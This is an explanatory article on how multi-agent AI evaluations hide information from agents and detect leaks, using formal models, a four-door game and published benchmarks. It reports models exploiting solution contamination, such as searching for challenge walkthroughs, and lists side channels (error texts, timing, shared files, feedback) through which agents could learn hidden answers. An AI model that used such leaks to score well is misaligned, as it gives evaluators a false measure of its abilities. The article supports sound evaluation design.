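# Private observations and observation logs as checks on information leaks in multi-agent AI evaluations

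## What multi-agent evaluations hide from their agents, and why

In a multi-agent evaluation, two or more AI agents work on the same task, together or against each other, and an evaluator scores the result. Today the agents are mostly large language models that can send messages and use tools. The environment is the program that holds the true situation, applies the rules and determines what each agent sees. The harness is the software that builds the models' prompts, carries their messages, runs their tools and records the run. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) classifies such systems by whether the agents' goals are shared, opposed or mixed, and by how much the agents can observe. Observability is full if every agent sees the whole situation, and partial if the agents' observations leave some of it out.

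Some designers hide nothing from their agents. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to work as a small company, in which any agent can read any teammate's full working record. This makes sense when the aim is to finish long tasks faster, but it is useless for measuring communication. If every agent has all the facts, one of them can solve the task alone, and the messages may not matter.

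*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark based on the "hidden profile", a group task from social psychology. In a hidden profile, the facts that everyone has favour a wrong answer, and the facts that favour the right one are divided among the members. In one HiddenBench task, four agents choose between three places of refuge without being told that their facts differ. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that a bridge leads there, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. North Hill is the right answer, but no agent can work that out from its own facts.

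Most of the tasks came from a generator, and the researchers kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents, before any discussion, got it right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with the facts split among them. Of 200 candidates, 57 passed. Across 15 models, groups with split facts reached 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. If a bug in the harness put every fact into every prompt, the group's score would presumably rise towards the single agent's, and readers would mistake the increase for much better teamwork.

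A bomb-defusal game that also restricts how agents communicate shows the same gap. *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) divides the job among three agents: one sees the bomb but cannot hear, one holds the manual but can only gesture, and one can cut the wires but cannot see. GPT-5.6-Luna solved 90% of the puzzles when a single agent had every view, the manual and the cutters, but only 41% of the same puzzles as a team of three. Across all seven models in the study, *Sanzaru* attributes about 60% of the lost games to communication.

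Evaluators also split information for other purposes. Google DeepMind added Werewolf and poker to its Game Arena, a public platform where models play each other, to test deduction, because chess has no hidden information (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a nine-player Werewolf game in which the three werewolves know each other, the seer learns one player's allegiance each night, and the villagers see only the public discussion and votes. To test negotiation, Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MASBench*, give each of five agents a private calendar and have them find a 20-minute slot that suits everyone without publishing the calendars. To test secret-keeping, YS, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOTOPIA-TOM*, wrote 160 workplace scenarios in which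 each agent holds some facts it may share publicly, some it may share only in a direct message, and some it must keep to itself.

In much early work on simulated conversation, one model wrote all the parts, with access to every character's private information. *Is this the real life?* (2024) compared that method with using separate agents, each given only its own character's information. The separate agents were worse at reaching their characters' social goals and spoke less naturally, so the single-model simulations had made the models look more socially able than they were.

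### The formal model

The standard mathematical description of a cooperative task in which information is split among the agents is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step of a decision process, the agents act, the situation changes and a reward follows. The process is Markov if the next situation depends only on the present one and the actions just taken. It is partially observable if the agents' observations may not reveal the situation, and decentralised if each agent must choose its actions from its own observations.

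As a tuple, in a common modern notation, it is

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, \{\Omega_i\}, O, R \rangle$$

Here $I$ is the set of agents, $S$ the set of states, and $A_i$ the set of actions open to agent $i$. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, \bar a)$ gives the probability that the state becomes $s'$ when the agents take the joint action $\bar a$ in state $s$. $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive, and the observation function $O(\bar o \mid \bar a, s')$ gives the probability that the agents receive the observations $\bar o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$, one each, after joint action $\bar a$ leads to state $s'$. The reward $R(s, \bar a)$ is a single number for the whole team. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define a local policy as a rule that maps the history of one agent's own observations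 to an action. A solution is a set of local policies, one per agent, that maximizes the expected total reward.

The component $O$ matters most to an evaluator who wants to keep something hidden, because it determines what each agent receives. The visibility rules, which set which agent may receive which information and when, therefore naturally belong in $O$. The hidden state is the part of $s$ that at least one agent is not supposed to know.

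The plain Dec-POMDP model has no separate place for messages, and *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) states that agents in a Dec-POMDP cannot explicitly share information. To let them communicate, a designer makes sending a message one of the sender's actions and puts the text into the receiver's next observation. An observation here is everything an agent receives at one step, including messages, tool results and error texts. The definition is this broad because a secret does as much damage in an error text as in the main prompt.

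Planning is harder when information is split among agents. Bernstein and colleagues prove that finding the best joint policy over a limited number of steps is complete for nondeterministic exponential time with as few as two agents, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. Polynomial-time algorithms do exist for one agent who sees the whole state. A leak that gives every agent the full state therefore removes what put the problem in the harder class. This doesn't establish how much a leak matters for a particular benchmark, because worst-case hardness is a poor guide to a given task, as Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) remark in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*.

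When the agents have different goals, the single reward $R$ is replaced by one reward function $R_i$ per agent, and the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the Dec-POMDP as the special case in which all the $R_i$ are equal. The opposite extreme is the two-player zero-sum game, where $R_1 = -R_2$. *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) uses "general-sum" for games with no such restriction on the rewards. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) notes that when agents have separate goals, there is no longer one definition of optimal play. An agent's score then depends on which other agents it played with. Agents also have reasons to lie or withhold information, so a message may be useless to its receiver. The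 states, observations and observation function stay the same, though, so a leak means the same thing in Werewolf as in a bomb-defusal team.

### Four doors and one bit

A very small game is enough to try these ideas on. One of four doors is correct, each with probability 1/4. Agent A sees which. Agent B does not, and must open a door. Before B chooses, A may send B a single bit, a 0 or a 1. Written as a Dec-POMDP, the game looks like this:

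| Element | In the four-door game |
|---|---|
| Agents | A and B |
| States | The number of the correct door, the bit A has sent (if any), and whether B has chosen |
| Actions | A sends 0 or 1; B then opens one of the four doors |
| Transitions | The correct door stays where it is; A's bit becomes part of the state |
| Observations | A receives the number of the correct door; B receives the bit |
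| Reward | 1 for the team if B opens the correct door, otherwise 0 |

The doors are equally likely so that B gains nothing by favouring one. The message is limited to one bit, which has too few values to name four doors, so that A and B face a real communication problem. Tessera and colleagues study a similar task called Speaker-Listener, in which a stationary speaker sees a hidden goal and guides a listener towards it through a narrow message channel. The four-door version is appealing because we can list everything B may legitimately receive: one bit, and instructions that are the same whichever door is correct.

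### Leaks and shortcuts

A leak is information about the hidden state that reaches an agent in violation of the visibility rules. In terms of the model, the software implements a different observation function from the one the evaluator specified. Suppose B tries to open door 5, which does not exist, and the environment returns an error message containing its internal record, including the correct door. B can now win every time, but winning this way is not evidence that A and B can make good use of a bit.

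A shortcut is any way to score well without the ability that the evaluation is supposed to measure. Machine-learning researchers took the term from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who use it in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Using a leak is only one kind of shortcut. When Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) search the records of test runs for flaws in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, they look separately for "ground truth access", where unintended information lets a model pass without doing the task, and "guessing vulnerability", where a small set of possible answers or an easy rule of thumb is enough. An agent that makes a lucky guess at the doors has therefore not used a leak. A leak also doesn't always become a shortcut,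 because an agent may overlook the information it has received. Mohl and colleagues' grading scale has one level for a clear violation that does not appear to affect the validity of the evaluation and a higher one for a violation that changes who passes.

Single-agent tests have a milder form of this problem. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution. They found models searching the internet for walkthroughs of hacking challenges, and at least 0.3% of the logs on the Cybench benchmark contained a success obtained this way. It would be rash to assume that the rate is as low in multi-agent tests, because the answer is often legitimately in another agent's prompt, and the same harness assembles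 both prompts.

An agent that knows a secret may have learned it through a fault in the environment. The original SOTOPIA, a simulator of social interaction, sent one shared observation to every agent at each turn. YS and colleagues found that once a third agent joined, agents received content meant for others, so they rebuilt the environment to compose a separate observation for each agent. Zarov and colleagues let their agents share nearly everything with each other, but still had to hide answers from all of them. The flaws they list from an audit of their training environments include leaked reference material and solutions that agents could recover from the environment itself. A score obtained through such a leak no longer measures what the test was meant to measure, and the remedy is to repair the software and run the test again.

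An agent can also give away its own secret in a message that the rules allow, which is different from the environment exposing it. In one of the scenarios of YS and colleagues, a human-resources agent helping to plan layoffs names an employee on protected leave in the public channel. The environment worked correctly, and the agent showed the kind of poor judgement the evaluation was designed to detect. In a *MAGPIE* (2025) negotiation over a gift for a colleague, an agent running on GPT-5 revealed its character's financial hardship, while one running on GPT-4 protected its strict $20 limit by presenting it as a principle of fairness. Such disclosures are common. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a social network of thousands of agents and measured a violation rate of 45.30% for OpenAI models, against 19.95% on an earlier single-turn test. Agents were eight times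 as likely to disclose something sensitive after they had watched another agent do so. All these researchers also call such disclosures "leaks" or "leakage". Reserving the term for faults in the environment is more useful for judging an evaluation, because it separates a fault in the test from a finding about the agent.

Some tasks can also be solved without the hidden information. As Tessera and colleagues point out, a hidden fact may not affect the reward, or the agent's own observations may already make it redundant. If door 1 were correct nine times in ten, B could ignore A, always choose door 1 and do very well, and preventing leaks would not fix this.

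Evaluators have three controls against leaks: private observations, controlled channels and observation logs. A private observation goes to only one agent. Gao and colleagues build this separation into the code of their Werewolf game instead of relying on the prompt, and argue that their analysis of the players' reasoning would mean little if a player could inspect the roles. A controlled channel is a route between agents that evaluators permit, limit and record. Any other route is a side channel, whether or not anyone intended it. These two controls specify what each agent may see and how information may travel, but evaluators still need to check what arrived. They do this with an observation log, a separate record for each agent of exactly what it received and when. In the four-door game, B's log should contain only the instructions and one bit. If it also contains the number of the correct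 door, the evaluator has found a leak.

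## Private observations and how software enforces them

The observation function of a Dec-POMDP produces one observation per agent but does not mark which parts of it the other agents also received. Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, add this mark in a model they call the factored-observation stochastic game. "Factored" means that they split observations into private parts and a public part:

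$$\mathcal{O}(w, a, w') = \big(O^{\text{pub}},\; O^{\text{priv}}_1,\; O^{\text{priv}}_2,\; \dots,\; O^{\text{priv}}_n\big)$$

Here $w$ is the state before the agents act, $a$ is their joint action, and $w'$ is the state that follows. Agent $i$ receives the pair $O_i = (O^{\text{pub}}, O^{\text{priv}}_i)$ and can tell which part is public and which is private. The function is deterministic, so a designer who wants noisy or shuffled observations adds the random draw to the state as a hidden variable. Observations do not automatically include the reward. In the paper's example, a thief can steal a wallet without immediately looking inside.

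Information is public if each agent received it in a way that makes it obvious that all the others did too, as when a player puts a card face up on the table. Information that everyone has is not necessarily public. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a traveller who wants a lift from the airport and a friend who would happily give one. Each knows what the other wants, but they have not talked about it, so the traveller should probably take a taxi.

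Splitting each observation into a public half and a private half makes an evaluator's job easier without changing the game. Every agent has the same information, choices and outcomes as it would if the halves were merged. With the split, the evaluator can confirm that the public half was identical for all agents, then check each agent's private half against that agent's visibility rules. With merged observations, the evaluator has to work out who else should have received each line.

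### Information states

Kovařík and colleagues represent the information available to an agent as its information state, the sequence of observations it has received and actions it has taken so far. The sequence starts empty. When agent $i$ receives an observation $O_i$, its information state $s_i$ becomes $s_i O_i$, and when it takes an action $a_i$, the state becomes $s_i a_i$. A policy gives the probability of each available action in each information state. If two courses of the game give an agent the same information state, its policy must therefore give the same action probabilities in both, even if they differ in ways the agent hasn't observed. A fact is hidden from an agent to the extent that its different possible values lead to the same information state.

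In the four-door game, B has received the instructions and one bit when it chooses a door, so it can be in only two information states. Suppose A and B have agreed that 0 means door 1 or 2, and 1 means door 3 or 4. B is then in the same information state when door 1 is correct as when door 2 is, and it must act the same way in both cases. A fixed policy names one door per information state, so it can win for at most two of the four doors, which is a chance of 1/2. Choosing at random between fixed policies only averages their results. The same counting works for other versions of the game:

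| What B receives before it chooses | Information states that B can use | B's best chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions only | 1 | 1/4 |
| The instructions and a bit | 2 | 1/2 |
| The instructions, then a bit or nothing | 3 | 3/4 |
| The instructions, a bit, and an error text naming the correct door | At least 4 | 1 |

The third row applies if A can stay silent. In the factored-observation model, every agent receives an observation at every step, even if it is empty, so B can tell silence from a 0 or a 1. An evaluator who expects a ceiling of 1/2 because the channel carries "at most one bit" would mistake a legitimate score of 3/4 for a leak.

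### Withholding a fact and forbidding its use

The harness can keep B from acting on the number of the correct door by leaving the number out of B's prompt. It can also give B all the information, including the number, and add an instruction such as "do not use what you know about the door". Evaluators face the same choice when one model plays several characters, or when one agent's prompt contains another's notes under the heading "do not use what you know about B".

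If B's observation leaves out the number, B's information state depends on the correct door only through A's bit, so no policy can use the number itself. If B instead sees the number and is told not to use it, its information state differs for each door, and whether its choices also differ depends on the model. Even an obedient model may let the number affect its choice. For example, if B knows that door 3 is correct and avoids it to show that it isn't cheating, it does worse than a player who knows nothing.

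*Is this the real life?* (2024) gives some idea of how much access to the other side's information can matter. It compared conversations written entirely by one model, conversations between two separate agents that each spoke for one character, and conversations between two such agents with each other's information in their prompts. The researchers ran 450 conversations per model in each mode, using 90 scenarios from SOTOPIA with five pairs of characters each. GPT-4 then scored, from 0 to 10, how well the characters had achieved their social goals.

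| Model | One model writes both parts | Separate agents, shared information | Separate agents, separate information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.44 | 7.45 | 6.95 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8.40 | 8.30 | 7.49 |

The middle column helps separate the effect of access to secrets from the effect of having a single writer. Giving the separate Mixtral agents each other's information closed 0.81 of the 0.91-point gap between the outer columns. For GPT-3.5, it closed only 0.50 of the 1.49-point gap, so about two thirds of that gap came from having a single writer.

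Two of the tasks show both effects. In one, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. The single writer, which had both lists of friends, first named the mutual friend 13% of the way through the conversation on average, and the separate agents 39% of the way through. In the other, a buyer and a seller bargain over a price. The single writer reached a deal in 94% of the conversations and the separate agents in 30%. Agents with shared information still scored well below the single writer, which suggests that the single writer did better mostly because it made both characters too agreeable. Training on its conversations easily produced the same behavior in separate agents. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on conversations by a single writer, separate agents running on it reached a deal in 93% of conversations.

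The prompts in the paper's appendix also show that a written instruction or note about secrecy guarantees little. In the version with separate information, the prompt for a character called Donovan lists the goal of the other character, Benjamin, as "Unknown", because the software has removed it. Both characters are also told that they "should not simply list" their friends' names, but in one of the printed conversations Benjamin names all five of his friends in a single question to Donovan. The prompt for the version with shared information still contains a note that Donovan's goal is "only visible to you", which is false in that version. The example prompt with separate information also gives Donovan one of Benjamin's secrets, that he is descended from an oil tycoon, although the paper describes each agent as having only its own character's information. Knowing this secret would not have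 helped anyone find a mutual friend, but it would matter in a test of secret-keeping.

GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are old models, and the size of the gap may be very different for current ones. The advice on reporting is less dated. The researchers had to read the code of the 2023 *Generative Agents* simulation to find out how it produced its conversations, and they found that an early version used a single writer. They proposed a "simulation card", on which a simulation's developers would state, among other things, what information the agents lack about each other.

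### Building one agent's context

In the nine-player Werewolf game of Gao and colleagues, only the game engine stores the true roles and the state of the rules. Before each decision, the engine determines the phase of the game and which players have to act. For each of them, a part of the harness called the context builder then assembles the material for the prompt:

$$x_i^t = f\big(H^t_{\text{public}},\; H^t_{i,\text{private}},\; S^t_{\text{visible}},\; A^t_i\big)$$

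The context $x_i^t$ for player $i$ at time $t$ has four inputs. $H^t_{\text{public}}$ is the history of public events, such as speeches, votes and deaths. $H^t_{i,\text{private}}$ is the history of events player $i$ was allowed to see, such as the seer's check results if the player is the seer. $S^t_{\text{visible}}$ is the public status of the players, including who is still alive, and $A^t_i$ is the set of action types open to player $i$ in this phase. The context builder leaves out the list of roles, the other players' private observations and the engine's internal objects.

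The context is closer to an information state than to a single observation because the inputs include whole histories. A language model usually retains nothing between calls, so the builder has to reconstruct what the player has learned so far at every turn. A mistake in the builder can therefore expose secrets from earlier turns as easily as those from the current turn.

The harness then serialises the context, converting it into plain JSON, a text format for names, numbers and lists, before passing it to the software that calls the model. Gao and colleagues do this so that an agent cannot reach hidden objects through references. Inside a running program, an object that represents a villager may contain a link to the game session, which contains the list of roles. If the harness passed on the villager object itself, a prompt template that printed every field, or a tool that the agent could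 call, might follow the link. JSON text has no live links, and it gives the evaluator a definite piece of text to inspect.

Serialisation does not protect against a builder that selects the wrong values, and a poorly written converter might follow the links and write out everything it finds. A value can also depend on a secret without naming it. In some of the experiments, the context includes estimates of how likely each player is to hold each role. The software computes them only from events that the player in question could see. If it used the true roles instead, the context would reveal them even without listing them. Gao and colleagues therefore test that updates to these estimates never read the true roles during a game, and also that each agent receives an isolated context.

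After the model responds, a parser extracts the action and a clean-up layer removes or rejects text that should not enter the game, including "role leakage" and anything resembling the model's private reasoning. A validator then checks the action against the rules, and if it fails, the system substitutes a safe legal action where it can. The clean-up helps keep private information isolated because each player's speech goes into every other player's public history. But the same layer would be a mistake in a test of secret-keeping such as SOTOPIA-TOM, because it would delete the disclosures the evaluator wanted to count.

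### Filtering messages at delivery

The context builder selects what a player may see just before the player acts. A system can also select earlier, when it delivers each message. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) does this for 22 games, from the prisoner's dilemma to Werewolf. Zhou and Sap also worked on the 2024 comparison, and the new engine extends the same SOTOPIA loop to more agents, but it does not repeat the comparison with a single writer. Every player is a separate agent with its own message buffer, and each turn it receives the messages added to that buffer since the previous turn.

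Each phase of a game has a scope, which is public, team or private. When a message arrives, the engine goes through the agents one at a time and applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the message has a list of receivers, only the agents on the list get it.
2. If the environment sent it without a list, everyone gets it.
3. If the phase is public, everyone gets it.
4. If the phase has team scope, the sender's team gets it.
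5. If the phase is private, only the sender gets it.

At night in Werewolf, a werewolf's vote to kill someone falls under the fourth rule and goes to the werewolves' buffers. The environment sends the result of the seer's inspection with the seer as the only listed receiver, so the first rule applies. In the morning the phase becomes public, and everything the players say goes to everyone.

The second rule is the weak point. If a programmer adding a new game forgets to list the receivers of an inspection result, the engine sends it to all the players. A safer default would deliver a message with no listed receivers to nobody, because a missing message usually breaks the game visibly, while an extra one may go unnoticed. Timing also matters because the scope depends on the phase, not the message. The engine has to deliver a werewolf's vote before the night ends, or the next phase's public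 scope will apply to it.

The filter also covers only part of the observation, the message history. The prompt template has separate slots for the agent's goal, its secret, the description of the game and the available actions. The goals and secrets come from a configuration file, so an error there could put the wrong secret into a prompt without any message passing through the filter.

In one experiment, He and colleagues filled another prompt slot with a strategy "playbook" that a model had written after reading complete records of earlier games, including every role's hidden moves. The playbook could leak secrets into the prompt, but only if it included details of a specific deal and an evaluator reused that deal.

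Results from the game Chameleon show why agents need to know which information is public. All the players except one, the Chameleon, know a secret word. Each player gives a clue to show the others that they know it, and the group then discusses who the Chameleon is. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the word itself as a clue, but GPT-5-mini named it in the discussion in 70% of its games and GPT-4o in 96%. Chameleons who had been caught guessed the word in 63% of games where someone had named it, compared with 15% where nobody had.

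The engine delivered these messages correctly, so this was disclosure by the agents, not a leak. It is hard to say how much of it was poor judgement. The rules list the Chameleon as a participant in the discussion, and its messages appear in the transcript, but He and colleagues point out that the prompt contains no warning to the others that the Chameleon reads their messages. In the factored-observation model, an agent can tell what is public. A test of secret-keeping should give its agents the same knowledge, and a label on each channel would be enough.

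### Filtering the state, and restricting who can communicate

Some environments contain much more than messages. *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) adapts a board game in which players with different economies trade resources, run production and bid for long-term assets in sealed auctions. At each decision, the environment filters the whole state by visibility and phase, then sorts what remains into four blocks. The private block contains the agent's own stock and production capabilities. The public block contains information about the other agents and the notices on a shared board, the market block describes the current auction, and the interaction block contains the active negotiations.

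This approach suits facts that change. A player's stock of food may change several times before the next decision, and the agent needs the current figure more than it needs old messages. But every field in the state needs a visibility rule. If a programmer adds a field for the highest bid so far and puts it in the market block, the auction is no longer sealed. SidConArena also sends each prompt to a module for one kind of decision, such as trading or bidding, and the module removes material irrelevant to that decision. An agent may therefore receive less than the visibility rules allow, so an evaluator should check for missing facts as well as extra ones before blaming the model for a bad bid.

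*Phantom* (Ardon, Vann and colleagues, 2022), an older framework from J.P. Morgan, restricts who can communicate with whom. Its agents are mostly programs that learn by trial and error in simulated markets. Each agent is a point in a network, and two agents can share information only if a link connects them. An agent can send a neighbour a message or expose a "view", a set of facts that the neighbour can consult at any time. An agent can give each neighbour a different view. For example, a seller might show its price and available quantity only to the buyers it is connected to.

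Ardon and colleagues promise "no information leakage among the agents", and prefer this design to a shared message bus, where a programmer would need extra code to check who may subscribe to what. The network prevents unconnected agents from communicating. Between connected agents, secrecy depends on what the programmer puts into the view. In the four-door game, A and B need a link, and if the view sent to B included the number of the correct door, the network would deliver it just as it delivers the permitted bit.

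### Hard cases

Many environments give an agent a list of its legal actions, and the list may depend on the hidden state. In the factored-observation model, an agent learns its legal actions "either by deduction or by being explicitly told". When Kovařík and colleagues define information states, they assume for simplicity that the agent can always deduce its legal actions, so two courses of the game with the same information state must offer the same actions.

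An agent learns nothing new from a list that meets this condition. The witch in Werewolf is told whom the werewolves attacked, so she learns nothing more if "save" appears on her list only after an attack. But if the wrong doors in the four-door game are locked and the environment lists only the doors that B can open, the list has one entry and B wins every time. Removing the list from the prompt would not be enough if B could try a locked door, receive an error and try again. The designer has to make all four choices legal and let B learn whether it was right only after it has chosen.

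The order of items in an observation can leak private information. Suppose the engine deals the three werewolf roles first and the harness lists the players in the order of dealing. Every villager sees nine names with no roles beside them, but the first three are always the werewolves. This is a leak even if the visibility rule makes the names public, because the villager also receives their order, which depends on the roles. He and colleagues shuffle the seats before each game so that a role does not always have the same seat. Shuffling works only if the new order is independent of the roles, which an evaluator can check by comparing runs.

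Identifiers can leak private information. Naming a player "wolf_2" obviously gives away its role, but a leak through a counter is easier to miss. If the engine numbers all messages in one sequence, a villager who receives message 14 and then message 17 can infer that two messages went to other players. The prompts in the 2024 comparison included the current turn number, which was harmless with two speakers taking turns. In a Werewolf night with one turn for each living werewolf, the same number could reveal how many werewolves were left.

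In the factored-observation model, this is not a leak, because every agent can count the steps. A designer who wants to hide the number of moves in a night has to make the whole night a single step or number the messages separately for each agent. The game's identifier can also leak the roles if it contains the random seed used to deal them, because an agent that can run the game's code can reproduce the deal.

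The three werewolves know who their teammates are. This knowledge is neither public nor, strictly speaking, a private observation, because all three receive it. Kovařík and colleagues mention an extension for such cases, in which each group of agents $P$ has an observation $\mathcal{O}_P$, and agent $i$ receives the pair $(P, \mathcal{O}_P)$ for every group it belongs to. The basic model is the special case in which only single agents and the full set of players receive observations.

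A designer could instead copy the teammates' names into each werewolf's private observation. Each werewolf would then know the names but could not be sure that the others had received them too, and might hesitate to rely on their help. An audit that treated any fact found in two agents' logs as a leak would also wrongly flag the shared names. SocialGym can deliver a message to any group through a list of receivers, but it puts only the message in each buffer, not the list. The receivers know who else has the message only if the rules or the message itself make that clear.

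## Controlled channels and the other routes information takes

Agents that hold different facts need a way to share them, or the evaluation measures only what each can work out alone. The evaluator gives them a controlled channel and should decide in advance who may send, who receives, when a message arrives, what form it takes and how much it can carry. In the four-door game, A sends B a single 0 or 1 before B chooses a door, so the channel carries one bit.

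Capacity depends on how many messages the receiver can tell apart. By the same counting as before, if there are $n$ equally likely doors and B can distinguish $k$ messages, B's best chance of winning is

$$P_{\text{win}} = \frac{\min(k, n)}{n}$$

Arrival time can raise $k$, just as silence can. Suppose A may send its bit at step 1 or step 2, and B can see when it arrives. B can then distinguish an early 0, a late 0, an early 1 and a late 1, which gives one message for each door. A well-coordinated pair therefore wins every time, even though the message text is still a single bit. To bring the ceiling back to 1/2, the harness must require A to send a bit and must deliver that bit at a fixed step.

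### Three channel designs in MASBench

Chu and colleagues use a different channel for each of the three tasks in MASBench. In the question-answering task, two agents hold different parts of the evidence and talk to each other. In the calendar task, five agents negotiate in a chat that all of them read. In the grid game, four to eight agents collect wood, sand and stone, see only the squares around them, and write to one teammate at a time. The timing and limits in this table come from the researchers' runs of MASBench with two existing agent frameworks, CAMEL and AgentVerse.

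| | Question answering | Calendar | Grid game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | The partner | Everyone | One teammate |
| Arrival | Before the partner's turn | Before the next member speaks | At the start of the next round |
| Form | Free text, or typed questions, evidence and answers | Free text, or proposals and votes | Free text, or fields for the sender's state, observations and plans |
| Limit | 10 turns in total | 5 rounds | 50 rounds, with at most one message per agent in each |

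An evaluator can check the group chat by confirming that all five agents received the same messages in the same order. That check doesn't work for the grid game, where eight agents have 56 one-way routes between them and each agent's record should be different. If the harness sends a message to the wrong teammate, the message will look normal in that teammate's prompt, so the harness has to store the intended receiver with every message.

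Arrival times matter too. In one grid game, an agent told a teammate that a warehouse had room for four units of sand. The teammate later arrived with four units and could see that there was no room, but it put the contradiction down to "a sync lag", trusted the earlier report and failed to deposit anything. Chu and colleagues could not establish where the wrong figure came from. To investigate a case like this, an evaluator needs to know at least when the sender wrote the message, when it arrived, and what each agent could see at both times.

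None of these channels is narrow. In the framework runs, a turn in the question-answering dialogue could be up to 4,096 tokens long (tokens are the word pieces a language model reads and writes). A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 17 bits, so a single turn could in principle carry about 68,000 bits. A complete calendar of five days in ten-minute units has only 720 free-or-busy marks, at one bit each. The calendar task forbids agents to publish their complete calendars, but a message of a few hundred tokens has room for one. Breaking this rule would not lower the success rate, which depends only on whether the final slot suits everyone, so an evaluator who cares about the rule has to check the messages for violations.

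The choice of channel also affects the score. GPT-5-nano agents found a valid slot in 2% of the calendar tasks when they had a structured memory and negotiated in free text. They found one in 42% when the negotiation also had separate phases for searching, proposing and voting. In the grid game, Qwen-Plus agents scored 53.4 out of 100 with no messages and 53.2 when the software picked receivers at random. They scored 59.8 when a routing step first decided whether a message was needed and then chose who should get it. Results from two evaluations are hard to compare unless their agents had the same channel.

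The software that ends a negotiation can also become a channel. In the framework runs, a separate checker reads the public chat after each round and looks for explicit agreement on one slot. It has no access to the calendars. If it did, and kept the negotiation open whenever the agreed slot clashed with someone's calendar, the agents would learn about the clash from the checker instead of from each other.

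### A boundary that only messages cross

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studies pairs of agents with separate interests, such as a customer who wants a hotel room and a hotel that wants to sell one. The environment passes only natural-language messages between the two. Neither agent sees the other's tools, tool results, reasoning or utility (the measure of how good a deal is for an agent). For example, the hotel agent can look up its inventory and prices, but the customer agent learns a price only if the hotel agent mentions it. One turn may involve up to ten calls to the model, but the other agent receives only the final text.

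This design makes auditing simpler because the evaluator has only one kind of item to inspect, but it doesn't limit what the text contains. The agent's prompt describes its utility under a heading with the words "do not reveal", which the agent may disobey. Each agent can also end the conversation with a tool, and the other side can infer something from when it does so.

The agents in these conversations often failed in a way that no boundary could have prevented. Shekkizhar and colleagues use "echoing" for an agent that drops its assigned role and starts to talk like its partner, as when the customer agent begins to offer the hotel's packages. In more than 2,500 conversations, the rate of echoing ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the setting, yet about 93% of all conversations still ended in a completed deal. An evaluator who saw a customer agent promoting the hotel might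 suspect that the harness had mixed up the two prompts, and could check the customer's observation log to find out. If the log contains only the customer's prompt, its own tool results and the hotel's messages, the agent caused the failure, not the harness.

### Side channels and the confinement problem

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* described unintended routes for information in 1973, long before language models existed. In it, a customer gives private data to someone else's program and wants the program to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this confinement and listed ways a program could defeat it. The program could save the data in a file for its owner to read later, send the owner a message, or encode the data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. If the system prevents one program from writing to a file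 while another is reading it, the program could open and close a file in a pattern, and the owner could read the pattern by repeatedly trying to write to that file. The program could also vary how heavily it used the machine, and the owner could detect this from how fast other programs ran.

Lampson used "covert channel" for routes that nobody designed to carry information at all, such as the load on the machine. Side channels in an evaluation are often more ordinary. A shared folder is a side channel if the rules do not allow agents to communicate through it, and information can pass through it even when no agent is trying to communicate.

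Completely isolating a program would solve the problem, but a program that cannot use anything outside itself is of limited use. Lampson's alternative was to let the customer decide what the program may put into each remaining route, and to have the system enforce that decision. An evaluator can do much the same by listing the routes and then closing each one or recording what goes through it. In the four-door game, the list might look like this:

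| Route | How B could learn the correct door | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | B searches a common store of notes and finds A's | Give each agent its own store, or record every read |
| Files and caches | An earlier step leaves a file with the door's number in a folder that B can list | Give each agent a fresh file system and a separate cache |
| Tool results | A tool returns the number in a metadata field | Return only fields on an approved list |
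| Error messages | The text for an invalid move includes the environment's internal record | Send a fixed text and keep the details where agents cannot read them |
| Scoring feedback | B hears that a door was wrong and tries another | Withhold feedback until the game is over |
| Timing | The environment replies more slowly when the correct door is 4 | Deliver replies at fixed steps and keep clock times out of prompts |

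Scoring feedback can leak information even if it never names the answer. A's bit narrows the choice to two doors. If B may try again after hearing "wrong", it always wins by opening one door and then, if necessary, the other. A designer may well want to allow a second try, but then has to raise the expected ceiling from 1/2 to 1.

Timing is the easiest entry in the table to overlook, because a language model has no clock of its own. It can still read a timestamp in a tool result, or measure a delay if it can run code. The prompt template that Shekkizhar and colleagues use includes the date but not the time of day. That would be enough for a hotel booking, but the agent can't use it to work out how long its partner took to reply.

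### Reference answers in training environments

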